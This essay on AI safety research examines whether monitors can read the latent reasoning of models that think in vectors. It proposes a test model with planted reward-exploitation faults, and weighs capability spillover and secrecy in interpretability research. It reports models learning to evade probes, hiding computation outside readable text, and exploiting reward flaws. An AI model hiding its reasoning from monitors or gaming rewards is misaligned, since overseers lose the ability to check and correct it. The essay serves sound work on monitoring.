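SWITCH writes ordinary text but can emit a marker to enter latent mode and another to leave it. It scored 79.3% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 53.6% for the best earlier continuous-thought method on the same base model and 80.6% for written reasoning. However, SWITCH still wrote about 1,700 tokens per problem, while the earlier methods wrote about ten, so most of its reasoning seems to have stayed in text.

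When Yang and colleagues applied the logit lens, the most likely word at every latent step was the marker for leaving latent mode. Only the first step showed much else. On a trigonometry problem, for example, words such as "inverse", "arc" and "angle" ranked below the marker. These words indicate the topic of the problem, whereas the lens on CODI showed intermediate results.

Yang and colleagues also altered the thoughts on problems that SWITCH had used latent mode to solve. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.3% when they replaced the thoughts with zeros, to 81.0% when they skipped the latent steps, and to 90.5% when they substituted random vectors of the same length. (These percentages would fit a sample of as few as 21 problems.) With random vectors, the model could usually answer without the information in its thoughts, which is evidence against Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the latent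 step does important work specific to each problem. Zeros may lower accuracy so much only because the model never received such an input in training.

Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, found the same pattern in a chess model with 14 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning raised its share of legal moves from 48% to 61% and stopped it from claiming checkmates that didn't exist. Replacing its thoughts with noise or with one fixed vector made no difference before or after this training. Removing the thoughts did slight harm, and replacing them with zeros cut the share of legal moves to 1% before reinforcement learning and 9% after it. Kshirsagar concludes that the improvement lies in the model's weights, not in what it works out in its thoughts. This is one person's study of one model, and choosing a legal move may not need several steps of reasoning. Move quality, which might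 need more reasoning, didn't improve.

So the evidence from harder tasks points less towards unreadable thoughts than towards unimportant ones, which makes these models poor tests of a monitor.

Cui and colleagues found that how much a model depends on its thoughts varies with its training. CoLaR, which trains each thought to match an average of several token vectors, scored close to zero on GSM8K when they removed its thoughts. CODI on Llama kept about 30%. Researchers therefore face an awkward choice, because the training that makes a model need its thoughts also ties those thoughts closely to text.

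A better task would use ordinary language but still have an answer key. For instance, a program could generate stories in which several characters move objects, exchange secrets and change plans, and record who knows what after each sentence. The latent reasoner would have to predict what a character does next. Researchers could then swap the model's latent thoughts between stories and check whether its prediction changes accordingly.

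### Shallow looping

Much of what researchers have learned about continuous thoughts has no counterpart in a looped model, which doesn't produce a chain of separate thoughts. It has no third thought, for example, that could hold the number 8. Blayney and colleagues, whose study is summarised in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026), found that each layer in a looped block settles towards its own fixed point, so after enough loops the vectors trace roughly the same cycle each time.

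Results from ordinary models may be a better guide to models that loop only a few times. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes probes that could predict whether a looped model's answer would be correct from the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, before it had stated any answer. A language model given the same 48 tokens did about as well in most comparisons, so much of the signal was also in the text. The paper also reports that probes could read more from Huginn as the number of loops grew. This suggests that familiar tools keep working with a few loops, although predicting a mistake is much easier than detecting a hidden motive.

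Public looped models also lack the extensive reinforcement learning that frontier models have had. According to Kshirsagar, Ouro's developers got no significant gain from reinforcement learning and blamed this partly on software that couldn't handle a varying number of loops. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) likewise reports that standard reinforcement learning has brought latent reasoners no substantial gains, and proposes rewarding the latent steps as well as the answer. If outcome rewards cause reasoning to drift, Ouro is a poor stand-in for a model like Astra, even if their layers are similar.

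Researchers comparing monitors on a looped model and an ordinary one would have to train both models on the same data and with the same outcome rewards to separate the effect of looping from that of training.

### Pressure to hide

A model needs both a motive and the ability to hide its reasoning from a probe, and no small latent reasoner has had much of either. Ramjee's model learned to respond to triggers, but its training did not reward it for evading detection. Wang and colleagues told Ouro to conceal a cue from a monitor that read its text, which is easier for a model than controlling its own internal vectors.

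The available evidence suggests that tests on small models will overstate how well monitors would work on large ones. Ordinary models have learned to evade detectors that work on their vectors when training rewarded them for it. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that frontier models already do consequential computation in meaningless tokens, and predicts that this will become more robust as models grow. Astra also had far more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor did.

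A monitor may become less reliable even if the model isn't hiding anything. Sullivan and Koller repeated each training run five times with different random seeds. In both the Llama and Gemma families, outcome-trained models were worse at following one another's reasoning than supervised models were, apparently because the runs had diverged. If reasoning in vectors diverges in the same way, a probe fitted to one version of a model may not work on the next.

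A developer may avoid much of the pressure on a model to hide its reasoning by keeping its probes out of the reward. To find out how much protection this gives, the developer can train one copy of a model against a probe and another without it, then test both with monitors that neither copy encountered in training.

### Methods can transfer when findings don't

A researcher could accept all these doubts and still hope to carry over the methods, without expecting a frontier model to keep its intermediate results where CODI does. The logit lens is an example from ordinary models, introduced by the blogger nostalgebraist in a 2020 post about GPT. Few people now need the post's findings about that early model's layers, but Fang and Marks used the same method to decipher a 70-billion-parameter model's reasoning.

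It has since worked on a large model that does more of its computation in vectors. DiffusionGemma, from Google DeepMind, has 26 billion parameters and drafts a whole block of text at once, then revises it over up to 48 steps. Each step passes the draft and a vector for each position to the next. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated that the model's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the matching ordinary model if people can't read what passes between steps, and only 1.1 times if they can.

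To find out which figure was right, they used the logit lens to reduce each vector to its eight most likely words, or to the words with a probability above 3%. The model did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science. With the 3% rule, the remaining words were mostly guesses at the final text at or near that position. This is much better evidence than a successful probe, because it shows that the model didn't need the removed information for those tasks.

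Researchers could try the same test on CODI by replacing each thought with a mixture of its closest words, but it might not work as well. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* reports that, on a typical problem, ten words cover at least 90% of the lens's probability for three of the four models it tested on arithmetic. The CODI version of Llama needs about 5,000.

Engels and colleagues caution that their result depends on DiffusionGemma's design, which turns each vector into a weighted average of word embeddings before passing it on. They add that a large amount of outcome-based reinforcement learning could make such vectors much more opaque. A method that transfers to a new model may still have a different error rate there, as the lens's early failure on Huginn showed. Researchers would have to measure the error rate again on each new kind of model, which requires a model with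 a known fault.

### A test model that would answer the objections

Most of what a convincing test needs already exists. Eight billion parameters is a reasonable size for the main model, and comparing it with a one-billion-parameter model built the same way would show whether detection gets harder with scale. Yang and colleagues trained SWITCH on a single machine with eight GPUs and released the weights, so a well-funded safety team could build and test such models. The team should also run the tests on a looped model such as Ouro-2.6B, because results from models that use continuous thoughts may not apply to it.

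The team should change the training signal in stages. All copies would start with supervised training that makes the thoughts necessary, as CoLaR's does. One copy would stop there. A second would then receive outcome rewards that act directly on the thoughts, using the method of You and colleagues on problems it can't yet solve. A third would receive the same rewards, minus a penalty whenever a probe flagged it. Before testing any monitor, the team should swap thoughts between problems and confirm that the answers change to match the swapped thoughts. If they don't, as seems likely for SWITCH, the model is unsuitable however well it performs.

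The planted fault should come from a flaw in the reward, so that no one has to write examples of bad reasoning for the model to copy. Models readily learn to exploit such flaws during reinforcement learning. Kshirsagar gave separate points for legal moves and good moves to a version of the chess model that reasoned in words. The model collected the easy points for legality, and its moves got worse. To test for hidden reasoning, the team could leave the correct answer in a file that the model is told not to use. The team can label whether the model used the file in each run by repeating the run without it, as Ferreira and colleagues did with hints. Some tasks should be easy enough that the model often sees the file but solves the problem without using it, so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting that the model saw the file.

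The team should keep at least four monitors out of the model's training: one that uses the logit lens, a trained decoder, a probe on different layers from the probe used in the reward, and a control that is given only the final answer. The team should fix each monitor's threshold in advance, perhaps at one false alarm per hundred honest runs, and test the monitor on unfamiliar tasks. With 400 dishonest runs, a measured catch rate of 90% would be accurate to within about three percentage points.

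If the monitors that read vectors clearly beat the control on the second copy, there would be much less reason to worry about inheritance from text. If they worked on the second copy but failed on the third, developers would have a strong reason to keep probes out of the reward. A sharp fall in the catch rate between one and eight billion parameters would weaken the case for preparation most, because it would mean that even careful work on small models gives a false picture of larger ones.

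## Whether the research hastens what it prepares for

To build a convincing test model, a safety team would have to train a latent reasoner whose thoughts help it solve hard problems. A company that wanted to sell latent reasoners would have to do the same, and it could learn from the team's results.

The research could do harm in three ways. It could produce better training recipes, and it could explain the vectors well enough for engineers to make models more accurate. Both would be capability spillover. It could also produce a decoder that partly works. This could do harm even if nobody built a more capable model, because laboratories might become more willing to deploy models whose reasoning people can't read.

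### Better training recipes

A method that makes a model's latent thoughts readable can also make the model easier to train. SIM-CoT did both for Coconut, whose training could otherwise collapse. A safety team looking for readable thoughts could easily have come up with the same method.

Retraining a known model reveals much less. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Fudan University used the published code for Coconut and CODI to train versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Training took about 24 hours on eight GPUs. Their CODI version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.7% on the GSM8K arithmetic problems, only about five points more than Shen and colleagues got from a Llama one-eighth the size. A safety team that built another such model would add little to what companies can already read, and they are unlikely to switch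 to latent reasoning because of a score like that.

### Findings that raise performance

A probe that detects when a latent reasoner's thinking has gone wrong can help an overseer monitor the model and help an engineer get more correct answers from it.

Huginn starts each run from random numbers, so it can work on one problem in several different ways. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (Du, Dong and Ning, 2025) used this to compare runs with right and wrong answers on simple arithmetic and short Python programs. The vectors from successful runs tended to converge on similar paths, while those from failed runs were more scattered. The two groups looked much alike in the early loops and separated later.

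They then trained a small classifier to predict from the vectors whether the answer would be right. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, the classifier scored close to 1 on arithmetic and about 0.8 on programming.

The classifier could have remained a warning system, but Du and colleagues turned it into a way of choosing answers. Huginn works on a problem several times, and the classifier gives each run a score. A program then picks a run at random and keeps it with this probability:

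probability of keeping a run = exp((its score − the highest score) / β)

If the program rejects the run, it picks again. Suppose the best run scores 0.9 and another scores 0.4. With β = 0.1, the program would keep the weaker run less than 1% of the times it came up, and with β = 0.5, about 37%. Du and colleagues advise against always taking the top-scoring run, because the classifier makes mistakes and may have scored that run too high.

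They tried the method on Huginn and also on ordinary models, where they treated the vectors in successive layers as the chain of thoughts. These are some of the results, with majority voting (taking the most common of several answers) for comparison:

| Model and test | One attempt | Majority voting | Choosing with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, GSM8K | 32.6% | 33.3% | 38.5% |
| Huginn, SVAMP arithmetic | 51.7% | 51.1% | 53.8% |
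| Huginn, programming | 27.8% | 28.8% | 29.9% |
| Llama 2 13B, GSM8K | 30.6% | 41.7% | 53.4% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 36.8% | 52.9% | 56.5% |

Oddly, a nearly perfect classifier added only two points on SVAMP. Huginn probably gives the same answer in most of its runs on a problem, so the classifier seldom has a right answer to choose over a wrong one. That would also explain why majority voting didn't help. If the runs do mostly agree, the classifier may score so well largely because it can tell easy problems from hard ones.

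The ordinary models gained much more than Huginn did. A company could get this benefit without switching to latent reasoning, so the finding speeds up AI in general more than it speeds up the switch.

A developer who uses a classifier to decide which run to keep also spoils it as a monitor, because the mistakes that get through will tend to be the ones it can't detect. The developer would need a second detector, built differently, to monitor what remains.

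*Unlocking the Black Box*, which appeared in June 2026, aimed to connect interpretability with performance. It first matched continuous thoughts to written solutions for 1,000 GSM8K problems. A linear map from the thoughts to the vectors at the ends of written steps raised their cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) by 0.61 compared with no map. Passing the thoughts through the output layer gave the right top word 38% of the time.

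They also trained a small network to give each vector a score that falls from the question to the answer, and the score fell steadily in 99% of chains. They take this as a sign of an orderly descent towards the solution. But they trained the network to produce falling scores, so the result mainly shows that the vectors contain information about how far along the model is.

The paper's causal experiments gave weaker support than its summary suggests. The paper calls the early thoughts critical, but removing all the thoughts changed only 10.7% of answers, and removing all but the first changed 8.7%. Inserting another problem's thoughts changed 2.5% of answers, while inserting its written reasoning changed 95%. Edits designed to push the model towards a particular answer changed between 21.5% and 24.1%. So the thoughts can influence the answer, but the model could usually reach the same answer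 without them.

The researchers then tried five ways of adjusting the thoughts while the model was running, without retraining it. One turns the thoughts towards where the linear map puts the matching written step. Another turns the second thought towards the last thought from a similar training problem. A third moves the second thought slightly in the direction that makes the correct answer more likely. The fourth moves the thoughts closer to word embeddings, and the fifth moves them so that the falling score falls further.

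| Model | Method | GSM8K, no adjustment | GSM8K, best adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Coconut | 50.4% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | CODI | 62.1% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Coconut | 44.8% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CODI | 60.7% | 62.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Coconut | 42.1% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | CODI | 58.9% | 59.8% |

All 120 comparisons across four test sets showed gains, ranging from 0.4 to 1.8 points. These gains are small, and some may not be real. The researchers say they chose the strength of each adjustment on a separate set of problems, using the Coconut version of Qwen, but the scores they give for that set are identical to the test scores, so they may have tuned the adjustments on the same problems they used for testing. They also don't explain how the third adjustment gets the correct answer. If it relied on an answer key, nobody could use it on a new problem.

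Their plan for future work is more concerning than the gains. They propose using their findings as an extra training signal to develop better training algorithms for latent reasoning, which would turn an interpretability result into a training method.

### Whether others would do it anyway

The usual reply to these worries is that capability researchers already publish heavily on latent reasoning, so a few more papers from safety researchers make little difference. This reply has some merit. *Unlocking the Black Box* cites three surveys of latent or implicit reasoning from 2025 alone. That paper and the study by Du and colleagues were mainly attempts to improve accuracy, so both would presumably exist even if no safety researcher had worked on the subject.

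The reply is strong when researchers retrain a known model with a known method. It also applies to most studies that use familiar tools on such a model, since several groups have now done this with CODI.

The argument that others would build latent reasoners anyway is weak for a method that removes a real obstacle, such as the instability that limited Ouro to four loops. The large literature shows that many people want to build these models, but not that they can solve problems like this one. If anything, such wide interest makes a solution more dangerous to release, because so many people could use it immediately.

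Companies may also pick up ideas from small academic models. The Information reported that the technique in Astra resembled one in a paper cited in the 2025 joint statement on monitorability. This was probably the Huginn paper, which appeared about 19 months before Astra. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI got the idea there or developed it independently, but work on a 3.5-billion-parameter model could matter to a frontier laboratory.

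A company might soon have solved the training problem without the safety team's help, in which case the team's work does harm only by making the solution come sooner. The benefits should be judged the same way, since some of them would also have happened anyway. For example, two projects independently made nearly identical repairs to the logit lens for Huginn, so neither alone made that tool available much sooner.

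### Months gained and months lost

We can put the comparison in terms of dates. Suppose laboratories will deploy deep latent reasoners before anyone has good tools for monitoring them. The time between the two is an unprotected period:

unprotected period = date the tools are ready − date of deployment

If a piece of research brings the tools forward by *a* months and deployment forward by *b* months, then:

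new unprotected period = old unprotected period − *a* + *b*

The research narrows the period only when *a* is greater than *b*. The numbers below are invented to show how this works:

| Case | Deployment | Tools ready | Unprotected period |
|---|---|---|---|
| No research | Month 24 | Month 48 | 24 months |
| *a* = 10, *b* = 2 | Month 22 | Month 38 | 16 months |
| *a* = 10, *b* = 12 | Month 12 | Month 38 | 26 months |

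The tools arrive ten months early in both lower rows. In the last row, the research still leaves people unprotected for two months longer because it helped the companies more than it helped their overseers.

The condition treats all unprotected months as equally dangerous, which they probably aren't. In the last row, the unprotected period is longer but ends at month 38 instead of month 48. If models keep getting more capable, the ten unprotected months removed at the end could be more dangerous than the twelve added at the start. But there would also be a year less to prepare laws, computer security and other safeguards. Research could therefore fail the condition even though it would reduce the danger, or meet it even though it would increase the danger.

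It also assumes that laboratories will deploy deep latent reasoners sooner or later. If a company would otherwise have kept its models reasoning in text permanently, research that persuades it to switch creates a period without adequate tools that would never have existed, rather than just bringing deployment forward by some number of months. If the tools were going to be ready before deployment, there is no such period to shorten, and the research does harm only if it speeds up deployment enough that it comes before the tools are ready.

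Tools also become ready gradually. A monitor might catch careless cheating years before it can catch cheating that a model is trying to hide. Even an excellent monitor protects nobody if companies don't run it, and in that case *a* is zero in practice.

Nobody knows *a* or *b* in advance, and *b* is harder to guess because most papers have no effect on deployment and a few could have a very large one. Suppose, in another invented case, that a project is certain to bring the tools forward by 4 months. It has a 90% chance of not affecting deployment and a 10% chance of bringing it forward by 60 months. The average *b* is then 6 months, so the project makes things worse on average. Because it would still help nine times out of ten, a team that looked only at the most likely outcome would go ahead.

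Progress elsewhere in the field could also change the balance. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki expects that AI-driven research could bring an avalanche of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He thinks AI will also help with monitoring, but probably not fast enough to keep up. If he is right, the obstacles to latent reasoning may fall soon no matter who works on them, so *b* would be small for most safety projects. Monitoring tools would still be slow to arrive without extra effort. This is some reason to do the work, though it rests on one person's forecast.

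The condition is too crude to calculate with, but it helps in choosing between projects. Another logit lens study of CODI probably has a small *a* and a small *b*. Testing monitors on latent reasoners with planted faults looks better, because few groups have done it and knowing how often a monitor catches a fault doesn't help anyone train a faster model. Making Ouro stable at eight loops looks worst. It might give researchers a better test model and eventually better tools, but a company could use the training method straight away.

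### When a weak tool becomes permission

Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project responded to the news about Astra by saying that companies shouldn't go further in this direction until alignment and interpretability tools are much better. If companies accepted that rule, researchers who built the tools would be helping to enforce it. But somebody has to decide when the tools are good enough, and a company waiting to deploy a cheaper or more capable model has a strong incentive to decide that they are.

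OpenAI's promise to limit further losses of monitoring has an exception for new ways to show good behaviour, so what the company allows itself to do already depends partly on new tools. Jeffrey G. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues call monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, which are its arguments that a model is safe enough to go ahead with. They say that monitorability can also come from a model's actions or its internal vectors, although OpenAI has so far also relied on the chain of thought. A decoder for vectors could therefore take over part of the role of readable text in those arguments.

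In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that the whole industry adopt a rule of this kind. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes his example of a milestone, "the development of a successor to CoT monitors". It adds that neither his post nor early reporting on it mentioned any other developer agreeing. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date.

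The proposal limits how capable models can become but doesn't rule out latent reasoning below that limit. Perplexity might not reveal a switch to latent reasoning. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity, and the same could be true of continuous thoughts that a company adds after pre-training. The proposal's effect therefore depends heavily on what counts as a successor. If developers reach the limit and monitoring research is lagging, as Pachocki expects, they will be under pressure to accept whatever monitoring tools they have.

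People will want a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring whatever happens to latent reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing moving beyond it. The post also collects evidence that models with better perplexity consistently do more without writing out their reasoning. As text becomes less informative, a weak tool for reading vectors will look better by comparison, even if it hasn't improved.

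A company could also easily find claims to support using latent reasoning. *Unlocking the Black Box* concludes that latent reasoning is "a robust and interpretable alternative to explicit CoT". But in the same paper, almost nine in ten answers stayed the same when the researchers removed every continuous thought. A reader who saw only the conclusion would think the main safety objection to latent reasoning had been answered.

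How much harm a weak tool does depends on whether people use it alongside readable text or in place of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor reading text catches 80 of every 100 harmful acts, and a tool reading vectors catches 50. If their mistakes are unrelated, using both would catch 90. If the company takes the tool as a reason to give up readable text, it will catch only 50. The tool then improves safety on average only if the chance of its leading to that decision is below 25%:

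(1 − chance) × 90 + chance × 50 > 80

But if the company was going to give up readable text anyway, the tool raises the number from 0 to 50, leaving aside monitors that watch the model's actions. People may agree about how well such tools work and still disagree about whether to build them, only because they disagree about what the companies would have done without them.

OpenAI released Astra with a substantial drop in monitorability and no new tool to make up for it, which is some evidence that companies don't wait for such tools. Expecting one may be enough for them to go ahead. One OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, predicted that within a year monitors based on interpretability would be at least as good as reading the chain of thought. Ryan Greenblatt doubted it, and said that if they did catch up, it might be because the chain of thought had lost nearly all its value.

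If people already base their arguments on tools that don't exist, withholding weak tools won't stop them. Measuring how badly the weak tools fail might do more. Ferreira and colleagues, for instance, found that a probe on one latent reasoner did barely better than guessing on unfamiliar questions. It would also help to set the standard before anyone has a product that depends on the result. Developers could agree that any replacement for a text monitor must catch at least as many planted faults as a text monitor does on a comparable model that reasons in writing, with no more false alarms and on tasks it hasn't seen before. Judging by results so far, the SIM-CoT decoder would fall far short of this standard.

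## Whether the work can stay unpublished and still be checked

A safety team could limit the spillover from its work by keeping the work to itself. But then everyone else would have to trust its results, including any claim that a monitor catches nine out of ten planted faults. A developer might release a latent reasoner because of that claim, so someone outside the team needs to be able to check it.

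### The case for withholding

The most sweeping argument for secrecy is that far more people, with far more money, work on making AI more capable than on making it safe, so most of those who can use a public finding about how models work will use it to build stronger ones. On this view, researchers should ask whether a finding helps safety more than capabilities, and assume that it usually doesn't. The same caution applies to ideas that are already public, because drawing attention to them spreads them further. Researchers should share ideas only with colleagues they trust, and keep quiet if they can't share them privately.

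One reader, commenting on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* by Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance. The reader argues that so few people work on interpretability (finding out what happens inside models) that each publication does a lot for the field's relative progress.

We can't settle this from the sizes of the two groups alone. Suppose a finding saves interpretability researchers 10% of their time and capability researchers 1%. Interpretability then speeds up proportionally about ten times as much as capabilities, however many people work in each field. But a large readership makes it more likely that someone will find a use the authors didn't foresee. That is a reason to be cautious about findings with unpredictable uses, but a much weaker reason to withhold a routine measurement.

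Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, takes a more moderate position. He told Hobbhahn and Chan that if he could coordinate everyone, he would create a large interpretability community whose members shared research freely with each other, kept it from the wider world, and promised not to use it to make AI more capable. He guesses that the field isn't yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and accepts that keeping research private would slow the field's growth. But if interpretability ever succeeds well enough to matter for safety, he expects researchers to find serious capability improvements first, and thinks they will need to be working in private before they find them.

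This plan would work only if researchers recognised the right moment and already had a private network they trusted. Another contributor to the same article points out that organisations have very little infrastructure for talking to each other securely, and wants them to build it early so that they aren't delayed later by not having it.

A separate argument for withholding some work is that future models will probably train on whatever researchers post online, including descriptions of how a model might misbehave. Researchers at Anthropic trained models on synthetic documents claiming that Claude often exploits flaws in its rewards. The documents contained no instructions for exploiting them, but training on them roughly doubled how often the largest model did so in simple tests. A detailed paper on how a latent reasoner could hide a plan from a probe might similarly teach later models to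 hide theirs.

The experiment is less alarming than it first seems, because the Anthropic researchers used up to 150 million tokens of such documents, far more than a few people could write about one threat, and the company's standard later training cancelled the increase. Secrecy about threats also has drawbacks. In biosecurity, people who can't discuss concrete dangers find it hard to compare them with other risks and tend to defer to senior colleagues. The argument for secrecy is strongest when threats are new, hard to think of and severe.

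Hobbhahn and Chan raise a more practical worry, which they compare to leaking a test set. If researchers publish all their tools for detecting deception, companies may train their models against them. The models would then pass the published tests but could still deceive people in ways the tests don't cover. Researchers therefore have a reason to keep some tests unpublished, even tests that wouldn't help anyone build a more capable model.

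### The case for publishing

Hobbhahn and Chan's basic case for publishing is that making AI safe is probably hard enough to need many people building on each other's work. People with few connections can't read documents that circulate privately, and newcomers need publications to get noticed. Researchers also take more care over their explanations and findings when they know others will read them.

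The blogger 1a3orn, whom one commenter quotes, argues that if interpretability is a set of software tools, it needs thousands of users who complain, fix faults and make small changes. A small closed group might complete it without much loss if it were instead a theory that needed one big insight. 1a3orn would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could by then look inside their own models fairly easily.

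Tools for latent reasoners have so far built on public work. The logit lens began as a blog post, and outsiders later adapted it to Huginn without needing permission.

Another commenter, who teaches at the University of Melbourne, points out that academics will publish something in any case. Many people with the skills for interpretability could also work on capabilities, and may publish capability research if they can't publish interpretability research.

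The best reply to this is that a tool good enough to matter for safety would also be good enough to matter for capabilities. One commenter calls this "one tech tree" and compares it to quantum mechanics, which didn't divide neatly into a branch for reactors and a branch for bombs. On this view, today's interpretability tools are safe to publish only because they reveal so little, so their harmless record is no evidence about better ones. Hobbhahn and Chan similarly argue that a few findings have most of the impact, so publishing five minor results without causing harm doesn't show that a major one will be harmless too.

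People disagree about what the best-known example shows. Anthropic had studied induction heads, parts of a transformer that recognise a repeated pattern and continue it. Hobbhahn and Chan count two capability papers that took this research as a core motivation, and say that the papers' authors confirmed it. Concern about one alternative to the transformer, H3 (short for "Hungry Hungry Hippos"), was part of what prompted Hobbhahn and Chan to write. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* concludes that two such papers probably won't speed up AI much, but still argues that most good interpretability research should stay unpublished, because the example shows that understanding a system can lead to improving it. A reply argues that H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much in either direction.

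*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* has stronger examples of open research improving models, crediting the field's sustained study of attention with many fundamental improvements. But much of that work was informal analysis by people who wanted better models, so it seems to be evidence about understanding in general more than about safety research.

Hobbhahn and Chan conclude that how widely to share work should depend on the finding. Researchers would first circulate work with high potential to advance capabilities among a few trusted people, and publish the rest widely. They think foundational insights carry the most risk because they can lead to new architectures or training methods. They see less risk in detection techniques such as probes, and very little in further evidence for a known finding. Stephen Casper, another contributor, says that if work is too risky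 to publish, it may often be good to avoid doing it.

### What outside scrutiny does

Outsiders who can examine research may find mistakes in it. For example, readers can check Ramjee's claims about the probe against the published results and see that one of the claims is wrong.

They can also repeat an experiment to see whether the result holds. Cywinski and colleagues disagreed with Dilgren and Wiegreffe about whether continuous thoughts help Llama with arithmetic, so anyone who had read only one of their studies would be too confident.

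Outsiders also bring rival explanations. Aswal and colleagues found the patterns attributed to latent reasoning in a model without any feedback between steps, which is a reason to doubt that latent reasoning causes them.

Finally, scrutiny lets people who didn't build a tool decide how much to rely on it. A regulator needs to know how often a monitor fails, on which tasks and on which models, and has good reason not to take the developer's word for it.

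The clearest example is Dilgren and Wiegreffe's retest, which showed that latent reasoners can often solve logic problems without their latent thoughts. A closed group could have run this test, because it is simple. Cywinski and colleagues ran a related check on their own model, so researchers don't always need outsiders to question their assumptions.

But a group that had spent a year building a decoder would have had little incentive to find out that the thoughts it decoded had no effect on the model's answers. Even if it had run the test, other groups wouldn't have heard the result and would have gone on interpreting thoughts that might not affect their models' answers either. A careful group that didn't publish would probably have discovered the problem eventually, but perhaps only after building several tools on a false assumption.

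Publication makes this kind of scrutiny possible, but open research can still go unchecked for years if nobody is interested enough to repeat it. Ramjee released the code and stories, for example, but that doesn't mean anyone will run the follow-up experiments.

### MIRI's closed research programme

In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares announced that the institute would make most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep those results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI was looking for new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and align than neural networks trained in the usual way.

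MIRI worried that it couldn't predict whether its insights would turn out to be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that people know how large the rounding error can be. This makes the calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing the method would not help anyone build more powerful AI. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning.

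MIRI also had a reason for the policy unrelated to leaks. Researchers reported that they flinched away from ideas when they hadn't worked out whether the ideas would be safe to share, and that they could think more freely at closed retreats. MIRI therefore expected the policy to speed up its research considerably.

MIRI said it expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get feedback from other scientists, help people elsewhere and raise money, and to be a burden in itself. It planned to offset some of the damage to recruitment and wasn't much worried about slowing down others, but thought it would probably bear the remaining drawbacks in full.

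Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus, partly because they felt they were moving too slowly. Soares didn't know whether they had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left. *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* repeats his verdict and says that policy and communications will probably take priority over research.

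This doesn't show that secrecy caused the failure. MIRI doesn't blame it, ambitious research often fails, and nobody ran the same project in the open for comparison. Secrecy also doesn't seem to have hurt MIRI's fundraising much, though harder fundraising was one of the expected drawbacks. Donors gave MIRI about $6.4 million in 2020, and it felt no need to hold a formal fundraiser.

But secrecy did make the failure less useful to others. Outsiders who hadn't seen the technical work couldn't help Soares decide between his three explanations, and they couldn't learn which approaches to avoid. While the project was running, they also had no good way to tell whether MIRI was protecting valuable secrets or had nothing worth publishing. A closed programme on latent reasoners would create the same uncertainty, although if the team later released its experiments, they would probably be easier to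 check than a new theory of AI.

### Conjecture's rules for keeping secrets

Conjecture, an AI safety company, wrote its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) to keep its research from speeding up the arrival of very capable AI. The policy sorts projects into three levels. Only named individuals can know about a secret project, defined groups can know about a private one, and anyone can know about a public one. Under the policy, any new technical project that could conceivably lead to capability progress should start as secret.

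At Conjecture, a coordinator who also leads the company knows about every secret and private project. A private project can be made public only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders when it published the policy, and named Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as examples of people it was considering.

The reason for restricting information even inside the company is a simple calculation:

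chance that nobody leaks = (chance that one person keeps the secret)^(number of people)

If 30 people share a secret and each leaks independently of the others, the chance that nobody leaks is 74% if each person is 99% reliable, 21% if each is 95% reliable, and 4% if each is 90% reliable. Leaks are a problem for Soares's large private community too. If 300 people shared a secret and each was 99.9% reliable, the chance that it stayed secret would be 74%.

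Conjecture designed these rules to prevent leaks, but some of them make research harder to check. It asks staff to share secret and private information by talking, and to avoid writing it down where possible. But to find errors, a reviewer needs a written record of what the team tried, including what didn't work. Staff also shouldn't know which secret projects exist unless they need to, so someone whose results contradict a colleague's might never find out. Conjecture recognises the general problem and says almost all ideas are valuable only because people share them.

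Conjecture's *A retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) lists publishing the policy among the company's early activities. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the policy worked, because they can't see the leaks it prevented or any mistakes it kept hidden. Anyone assessing Conjecture's research also has to allow for work it may never have released.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 instead of withholding it permanently. In February 2019, it published a paper on the model but released only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the largest to produce fake news and spam. It released the two middle versions in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. In the meantime, it worked with outside research groups that were studying how people might misuse the model and how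 to detect its output.

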